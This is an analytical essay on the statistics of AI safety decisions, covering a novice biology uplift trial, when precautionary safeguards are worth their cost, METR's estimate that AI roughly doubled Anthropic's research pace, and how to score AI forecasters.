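The power of a trial is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. For two groups of n people with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the required size is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 1.282 for 90% power. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they chose. The experts and forecasters they surveyed also predicted rates that were too high, 12% and 27%.

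When only 5% of people succeed without models, a trial of this size can reliably detect only a very large effect. The table assumes this is the true rate and uses Fisher's exact test, which the researchers chose because successes were rare.

| True success rate with models | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 5% (no effect) | 2% |
| 10% (doubled) | 20% |
| 15% (tripled) | 57% |
| 19% (nearly four times as high) | 80% |

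After five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 for a significant result. Hong and colleagues give higher figures for power, about 36% if the models doubled the odds of success and 73% if they tripled them, which are closer to what the less strict test in their original plan would give. Even by their figures, the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds about two times in three. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%, it would have needed about 380 people per group, five times as many as it had.

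### No effect shown, or shown to have no effect

The confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with models that cut novices' chance of success by three-quarters and with models that more than double it, so the non-significant result does not show that the models have no effect. According to the paper's abstract, the models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures. The main outcome establishes this only if "substantially" means much more than doubling.

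Equivalence testing is the standard way to show that an effect is small. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They then try to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large in either direction. With a 5% error rate, they do this by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For a safety threshold, only the upper end of the interval matters, because the risk is that the model makes novices more capable.

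If the margin were a doubling of the success rate, the trial would fail, because the upper end of its 90% interval is about 2.2. It would pass if the margin were a tripling, but Hong and colleagues designed the trial to look for a benefit and set no margin. Someone who picks the margin after seeing the interval can always find one that passes. If models made no difference and one novice in twenty succeeded, a trial would need about 490 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

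Statistics can't determine the margin, and Hong and colleagues note that specialists have not agreed on how much uplift to novices is meaningful. Doubling the success rate from 5% to 10% would matter little if ten people in the world were trying to make a weapon, but a great deal if ten thousand were.

### An analysis chosen afterwards

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks. Their preferred model uses partial pooling across the tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

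This estimate uses much more of the data than the main outcome, which is based on nine successes. The researchers also chose among four models by cross-validation and published all four. The pooled estimates broadly agreed, which leaves less room for picking a convenient answer. But the researchers decided to pool the tasks only after seeing that the planned analysis was uninformative, and a different pattern of results might have led them to a different analysis. They also changed the main test and relaxed the criterion for success on one task after the trial began. Those changes matter less because they came before the researchers knew who was in which group.

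The prediction for a "typical" task further assumes that the five tasks are a sample from a wider population of similar tasks, although nobody drew them at random. Five tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies between tasks, so the prediction depends a good deal on the prior.

Other results also favored the models but are weaker evidence than they look. On growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). But attendance came after random assignment, so the regular attenders in the two groups may differ in other ways. The trial also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and the models had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as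 19%.

People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. That is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because a person who gets past an early step is counted again at each later one.

A reasonable best guess at the average benefit per task is 1.4, though it is only probable, not confirmed, that there is any benefit. A second trial that named the pooled estimate as its main outcome in advance could confirm a benefit with far fewer people than one that counted only complete successes.

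### What the trial can tell about later models

The trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI. Later models may make fewer of the technical errors that held participants back, and novices may learn to use them better. In the trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image, which may be a sign that they got less help from the models than they could have.

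The success rate without models is more durable than the effect of the models, since it depends on the tasks and the people. A later trial with the same tasks could use the five successes out of 76 as prior information about its comparison group and plan for a realistic rate. The estimate of 1.42 doesn't carry over to newer models, and it isn't a lower bound for them because its interval includes values below 1.

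### Deciding before the evidence is in

In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic had to decide on safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, so it applied them as a precaution without having determined that they were necessary. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its existing ASL-2 protections.

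Anthropic's policy requires the stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold, and for one that Anthropic has not yet determined is sufficiently far below it. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, asked how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but in the second case Anthropic makes no claim about what the model can do, and says it may remove the safeguards if further tests show that the model is below the threshold.

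OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use other software. It rated the agent "High" in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The agent did no better than earlier models on one set of virology questions, but it answered four of ten hard questions correctly on another test, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing ones that o3 usually got wrong favours any other model.

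OpenAI argued that small gains add up. If each new model scores two points higher than the last, and the margin of error on each comparison is four points, no model is significantly better than its predecessor, but after five releases the score has risen ten points. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could cross a threshold without ever seeing a significant change.

The precautionary rating soon became routine. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, and in August 2026 it treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

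GPT-6 Astra raised the same problem at a higher level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, after more tests, it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI now believed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Fortune (2026), Astra was the first model above that threshold that OpenAI planned to release.

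The later rating supports OpenAI's caution in August, but a single case is weak evidence of how often such warnings prove right. Readers can't infer that rate from the phrase "cannot rule out" either, since a developer could use it with a probability of 1% or 90% in mind.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A simple rule from decision theory shows how high the probability has to be. Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the expected loss if the model is over the threshold and has no safeguards. Assume for now that the safeguards prevent the whole loss. Applying them costs C whatever the truth, and leaving them out costs pL on average. The developer should therefore apply them if pL > C, or

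p > C/L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost $50 million in computing, staff time and lost business, and that an unprotected model over the threshold has a 1% chance of being used in an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. Then C is $50 million, L is $10 billion and C/L is 0.5%, so the developer should apply the safeguards even if it is 99% sure that the model is below the threshold.

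Real safeguards prevent only part of the loss. If they prevent a share e, the rule becomes p > C/(eL). With e at 60%, the safeguards are worth applying when p exceeds 0.8%. Suppose a long delay to the release would cost another $2 billion and raise the share prevented from 60% to 90%. The delay is worth its cost only if p exceeds 2/(0.3 × 10), or 67%. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability may therefore have good reason to add safeguards but not to delay the release.

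The rule also shows how much a trial could change the decision. Suppose the developer counts a model as over its threshold if it doubles novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, and starts with p at 10%. Exactly four successes among 77 people would occur 20% of the time if the models made no difference and 6.2% of the time if they doubled the rate. Bayes' rule then gives

0.062 × 0.10 / (0.062 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.033.

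The trial usefully lowers p from 10% to 3.3%, but that is still more than six times the 0.5% at which safeguards become worthwhile. Only zero or one success would have brought p below 0.5%, and if the models made no difference, a result that low would occur in about one trial in ten. Developers could make this calculation before paying for a trial, to see whether any likely result would change what they do.

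### Who should have to prove what

The low value of C/L is the main argument for making developers show that a model is below a threshold before they leave out safeguards. Tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do because of under-elicitation, and OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound on capability. And if safeguards were required only after a model was shown to be dangerous, a developer could justify weak ones by running a trial too small to find anything. Anthropic adds that safeguards take time to improve and that it wanted experience with them before they became necessary. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for taking this approach when it rated ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence of risk.

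Developers also have a financial reason to set the threshold too high. They pay most of C, but other people would bear most of L. In the example above, a developer that expected to bear only 5% of the loss would count L as $500 million and apply the safeguards only above a probability of 10%, twenty times the level best for everyone. This is an argument for having someone other than the developer set the rule.

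False alarms do harm, however, and a low threshold guarantees many of them. If a developer applied safeguards to 200 models that each had a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, about 199 would be false alarms. That would not show the rule was wrong, provided C included all the harm and expense of the safeguards. Anthropic accepts that its filters will block some legitimate requests and add moderately to computing costs, and it reduces the harm by exempting some vetted organisations. Astra's precautions were more burdensome. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development.

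Some of these costs come from reduced safety. A model that finds security flaws helps the people who repair them as well as attackers, and a biology filter can obstruct vaccine research. If holding back a model leaves hospitals easier to attack, the extra damage belongs in C. Raising C from $50 million to $1 billion raises the threshold in the example from 0.5% to 10%.

A rating also loses its meaning if developers give it to every new model, because outsiders can no longer tell a model that barely raised concern from one that clearly passed the threshold. Publishing an estimated probability alongside the rating would show the difference and let people check the developer's calibration over time.

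According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead requires a safety margin below each threshold, to allow for weak testing, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail. They find that developers' own frameworks often omit such margins. A precautionary rating acts as a margin of unstated size, which the developer can widen or narrow from one model to the next, and Anthropic's "sufficiently far below" has the same weakness.

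Requiring proof of safety can also produce paperwork instead of knowledge. Developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these can't rule out unknown risks and may give false reassurance. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues add in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that a finished safety case no longer shows that decision-makers understand it, given time pressure and the use of AI to write some of the documents. They propose that decision-makers state what they don't understand and whether it matters, and that others test their ability to explain and challenge the argument. The researchers have not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers.

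The cost-loss rule is most useful when people roughly agree on p. If one expert puts p at 0.1% and another at 5%, only the second will think a safeguard with a C/L of 0.5% is worth its cost. Both would accept a cheaper safeguard with a C/L below 0.1%, so reducing the cost of safeguards can sometimes settle a dispute that more testing would not.

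## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

Safety thresholds also cover AI research itself. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear faster than developers can test for them. In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic is a single company, and nobody can rerun its last year without AI for comparison. During 2026, Anthropic and METR instead used surveys, timed tasks, counts of code and test scores, which measure different things and often give conflicting results.

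### A staff survey that proved little

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff about their use of the model.

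METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a small survey. In a survey of 20 people where 19 say no and one doesn't answer, the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who would say yes is 14% if the missing answer would have been no, and 22% if it would have been yes.

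A larger sample would give a better estimate of what the staff believe, but the staff could all be wrong. METR also thought the argument focused too much on full automation, because AI could greatly accelerate research long before it replaced the researchers.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed from the report's evidence alone, but that its own tests of Opus 4.6 indicated that the model could not do the research, and that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any major field since its release.

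Bayes' rule shows how a conclusion can be right and still poorly supported. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that Opus 4.6 can't automate research, and expects such a survey to come out negative 95% of the time if it can't and 60% of the time if it can, since staff may not have discovered everything the model can do. The negative result multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the probability from 80% to 86%. If METR's other evidence was 20 times as likely from a model that can't automate research as from one that can, that evidence alone would raise the probability from 80% to nearly 99%.

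The weak survey did no harm in this case, but Anthropic has to ask the same question about every new model. A survey that comes out negative 60% of the time for models that can automate research would wrongly clear most of them. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing, finer answer options and other indicators that would give earlier warning.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

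METR had already tried to measure the effect of AI on programmers directly, in randomised trials. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long each one took. METR (2026) compares the first trial, from February to June 2025, with a second that began in August 2025. The second had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

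| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Neither result from the second trial is statistically significant on its own, since both intervals include zero. But the gap between the first trial and the returning developers' later result is more than twice its standard error, if the intervals are 95% intervals and the two results are independent. So either the tools or the people and tasks that entered the trial probably changed.

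The people and tasks certainly changed. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

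In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time to two hours on three of them and saves 24 minutes on each of the other seven. If the developer submits all ten to the trial, the measured time saving will be 27%. If the developer holds back the three tasks on which AI helps most, it will be only 4%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the seven submitted tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

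Other problems probably also made AI look less useful than it was. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI came out too short. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long they had spent on the agent's task. METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds and only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was. It also noted that selection seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

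Some flaws could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers with AI sometimes chose different kinds of tasks or produced work of different quality, so an hour saved may be worth more or less than an hour of their old work.

No alternative design avoids all of these problems. METR could assign whole people, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from withholding tasks they want to do with AI, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent selective submission, but those tasks might not resemble the developers' real work. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

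### Why feeling faster is poor evidence

Surveys avoid these problems because people can report on all their work, but people are bad at judging their own speed-up. Developers in METR's first trial estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff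 put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as gains for the company.

Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate for the work people had in mind, the company could be moving only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes people 12 times faster at 55% of the work and does nothing for the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 = 0.496 of the original time, so it gets done about twice as fast. Even if AI made that 55% instantaneous, the whole job would get done only about 2.2 times as fast.

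Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models to estimate the resulting increase in a researcher's total output, and every model gave a more than twofold increase from coding agents alone. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

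The result holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In one simple model, research output is proportional to the square root of coding multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has grown only fourfold and output has doubled. If it writes four times as many, output has risen by only about 40%. Even if output per researcher doubles, the company's rate of progress may not, because it also depends on the computing power available for experiments.

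### A line at two, and an estimate just below it

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached its threshold and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR analysed the company's private numbers and got a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but a reader could just as easily have assumed a factor of 1.2. METR reviewed the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

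Anthropic's published estimates then rose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the document Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a factor of at least 1.5. The one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's assessment, published on 5 November, put the acceleration in test scores at 1.9. METR explained that its figure was higher than the one for Haiku because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released, so the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't show that research sped up between the two reports.

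METR carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October, with access to internal test scores, training data, surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. It concluded that in October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

### How METR measured the change in pace

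Most of the public evidence concerns AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI includes some private benchmarks and, like the second of Nguyen and Fithian's time-horizon models, uses item-response theory. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

A simple formula for a trend that changes slope at time t₀ is

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀).

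Before t₀ the score rises by b points a year, and afterwards by b + c, so the acceleration is (b + c)/b. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the acceleration is 1.9. METR's 95% confidence interval around that figure was 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, as often happens when a ratio's denominator is uncertain. If we treat it as a probability distribution with the same skew, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. So the test scores alone were not enough to determine whether the acceleration exceeded Anthropic's threshold of 2.

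The interval also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. According to Rodriguez, METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still gave about 2. But if METR chose October 2025 as the date of the change because the scores seemed to bend there, the usual interval would be too narrow, because an analyst who can choose the date can often find a bend in random variation.

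### A steeper trend or a single jump

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for such a jump reduces the estimated acceleration to about 1.4.

The invented figures below show why one year of data can't easily separate the two readings. Before the change, scores rose by 10 points a year, and any jump happened within six months after it.

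| What happened | Gain after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper trend, no jump | 9.5 | 19 | 28.5 | 1.9 |
| Jump of 5 points, somewhat steeper trend | 12 | 19 | 26 | 1.4 |
| Jump of 9 points, old trend | 14 | 19 | 24 | 1.0 |

All three have the same total gain after 12 months, but they differ in how they got there and in what comes next, so the models after Mythos matter most. thezvi points out that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that adding the unreleased models makes this explanation untenable. Outsiders can't run those models, so they have to trust the scores that Anthropic gave to METR.

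Telling a one-off jump apart from a steeper trend is a general problem in measuring AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best-fitting curve jumped once when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as steeply as before, but several other accelerating curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

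Ord's objection is a good reason to doubt that the scores alone establish a factor of 1.9. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but his reply relies on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

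### What Anthropic's scores are compared with

The result also depends on the earlier trend. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the example were 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise to 19 would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.6, not 1.9.

Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when people compare its models with other companies' models instead of its own past ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes an early version of this argument, from April. Naam had calculated that Mythos broke Anthropic's own trend, but only because Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison meant anything. Mowshowitz thought it did, but argued that a company whose models had always scored below its rivals' on the index Naam used, and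 then no longer did, had still departed from its trend.

In its November report, METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. Catching up can be real progress, but it can also be easier than advancing the frontier because a company can learn from what others have done. An acceleration due to catching up would be less likely to last. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result against public data. He expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

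Even if the comparison is fair, "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis questioned this assumption for measures of capability in general. If points above a certain score are easier to gain than those below it, the trend will bend upwards there even if research stays at a steady pace.

The index also covers mainly tasks that are easy to grade. Naam argues that such benchmarks overstate real research ability, but he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released records comparable to OpenAI's. His argument therefore can't refute METR's finding about Anthropic. METR also sees evidence that benchmarks can understate progress. AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics, yet their scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, which can happen when models have nearly mastered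 a test.

### Why METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI

METR judged that most of the acceleration in October came from AI. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was about 80%, and Infobae adds that METR considers this number very uncertain.

Part of the argument is ruling out other causes. METR is confident that the cause is not faster growth in the computing power used for training. That power was already growing before October 2025, so the old trend already reflects steady growth, and only *faster* growth could have made the trend steeper. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. This kind of argument can fail if the list of alternatives is incomplete, or if several smaller causes together produced an acceleration that none could have produced alone.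 METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

There is also some direct evidence for AI's role. The acceleration seems to begin about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, though other things at Anthropic may have changed in the same months. Researchers said they found promising directions because they could now give Claude many ideas to try at once. Anthropic says that Claude led almost none of its research work early in the year and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. If that quarter took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from AI assisting people with the other three-quarters, and Anthropic's staff told METR that assistance was the main way AI sped up their research.

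Anthropic had given a different explanation in April for the gains in Mythos. After interviewing the people involved, it confidently attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the weaker AI models of the time. It described the interviews as its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

The April and November explanations are compatible, because METR says AI's contribution grew over time. But Mythos is part of the steeper trend METR measured. If people were responsible for the jump at Mythos, the 80% figure may be right for the pace in October but too high for the whole year's extra progress.

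### What a factor of two and a share of 80% imply together

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If R is the current pace relative to the old one, and s is the share of the extra pace that comes from AI, the pace without that extra help would be

1 + (1 − s)(R − 1).

With R = 2 and s = 0.8, other causes alone would have raised the pace by 20%, from 1 to 1.2. AI raised it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of 1.67. AI's extra help would account for 0.8 of the current pace of 2, or 40% of current progress. The credit can also be divided by splitting the factor of 2 itself, which gives AI a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. The difference between 1.67 and 1.74 is small compared with the uncertainty in R and s.

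| Current pace relative to the old one | AI's factor if its share is 50% | AI's factor if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 2 (METR's best estimate) | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 1.50 | 2.14 |

The old pace already included whatever help AI gave before October 2025, so these factors measure only what AI has added since. They also don't show what would happen if Anthropic lost its AI tools, because staff who have reorganised their work around AI might for a while be slower than they were before they had it.

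Whether Anthropic has crossed its line therefore depends on how the line is read. If AI alone has to double the pace, as Rodriguez's description suggests, METR's best estimate of 1.67 falls short, and with a share of 80% the total pace would have to reach 2.67. If overall progress only has to double, METR's estimate is right on the line. METR's Ajeya Cotra, reading the report alongside Anthropic's policy, thought the company appeared to have crossed it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic then said so itself in a filing for its stock market listing, citing both the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

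### How much to believe when the evidence is secret

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version does not adequately support METR's conclusion either, by the standard that METR applied to Anthropic in May. METR more or less concedes this in the report's opening, where it admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal (published in German translation by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

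Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That is a serious reason to keep the details out of a public report, but not to withhold them from other qualified reviewers.

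Anthropic could remove evidence from the report, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and say how much they depended on the removed evidence. Selective redaction could therefore make the published evidence misleading without changing METR's conclusions. Those conclusions are more vulnerable to Anthropic's influence over what METR saw. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and two of its staff spent a lot of time collecting data and doing analysis for the project.

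Neither METR's nor Anthropic's incentives clearly favor a high or low estimate. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies it works with give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress might attract investors, but crossing the threshold would also make expensive security and monitoring commitments take effect sooner. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

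Much of the redacted material that METR could see also had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together, and the METR team disagreed among themselves. Their range of 1.3 to 3 is an overall judgement, not the result of a formula like the one that gives 1.5 to 2.8 from the test scores.

No single measure tracks automation perfectly, but using several can compensate for the weaknesses of each. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track measures including staff surveys, randomised comparisons, how researchers spend their time, and the split of spending between computing and staff.

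This works only if the faults are different. Suppose a reader starts with a 25% probability that AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's research, and that the test scores, the surveys and the interviews are each three times as likely if it has as if it hasn't. If the three are independent, the probability rises to 90%. If staff repeat in the interviews the impressions they gave in the surveys, the interviews add nothing and the probability rises only to 75%. METR reports that surveys and interviews are consistent with a doubling of the pace, but both rely on the same company's staff judging how much faster they feel, and that kind of judgement misled the programmers in METR's first trial.

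Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models have been improving faster since late 2025, because that finding held up in many versions of METR's analysis and in at least one outside check by a sceptic. The size of the acceleration is less certain. For example, giving METR's estimate of 2 a weight of 70% and Ord's 1.4 a weight of 30% yields about 1.8. The 80% share deserves the least confidence, because very little of the reasoning behind it is public.

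McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, but this would not be an independent check. A second outside team with the same access would be more useful, because it could show whether other experts interpret the hidden evidence as METR did. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. A subpoena could let other experts see the full report without making it available to rival developers.

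## How well forecasters of AI progress have been calibrated

Outsiders who can't see the evidence behind METR's estimate have to rely on METR's judgement. Forecasters of AI progress are easier to check, because anyone can compare the probabilities they stated with what happened. Several groups now have track records: experts, superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests), the forecasters who wrote a well-known scenario, and AI systems. Most of these records are short, and a few surprises dominate them.

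### What a Brier score contains

A calibration table groups forecasts by stated probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. Here is one for an invented forecaster who has answered 100 questions.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

This forecaster is overconfident at both ends. The average Brier score is 0.225, and a standard formula splits it into three parts:

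Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

Here nₖ is the number of questions given probability pₖ, oₖ is the share of those events that happened, and ō is the share that happened across all N questions. The first term measures miscalibration and is 0.025. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is 0.04, and the formula subtracts it because lower scores are better. The third, base-rate uncertainty, is 0.24 and depends only on the questions.

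Someone who knew that 40% of the events would happen, and gave 40% every time, would score 0.24. The forecaster beats this baseline only slightly, but would have scored 0.20 by saying 20% and 60% instead of 10% and 80%. Base-rate uncertainty also makes it misleading to compare scores from different sets of questions. If only 5% of the events happen, answering 5% every time scores below 0.05, so a forecaster who scores 0.06 on those questions has done worse than this baseline.

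### When 13 out of 20 proves little

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of 20 independent events. If the forecaster is calibrated, 16 will happen on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8. There would still be about a 9% chance of 13 or fewer happening, so 13 is weak evidence of overconfidence. The 30 out of 50 in the table is much stronger evidence, since it is 3.5 standard deviations below the expected 40.

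Questions about AI are rarely independent. Suppose the 20 questions ask about benchmark scores at the end of the year, and many depend on whether one company releases its next model in time. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, the 20 questions are worth about four. The standard deviation rises to 3.9, and 13 is then less than one standard deviation below 16. Another 180 questions of the same kind would bring the effective number only to 4.9.

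### Tournament forecasts of AI benchmarks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks took part. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that came true.

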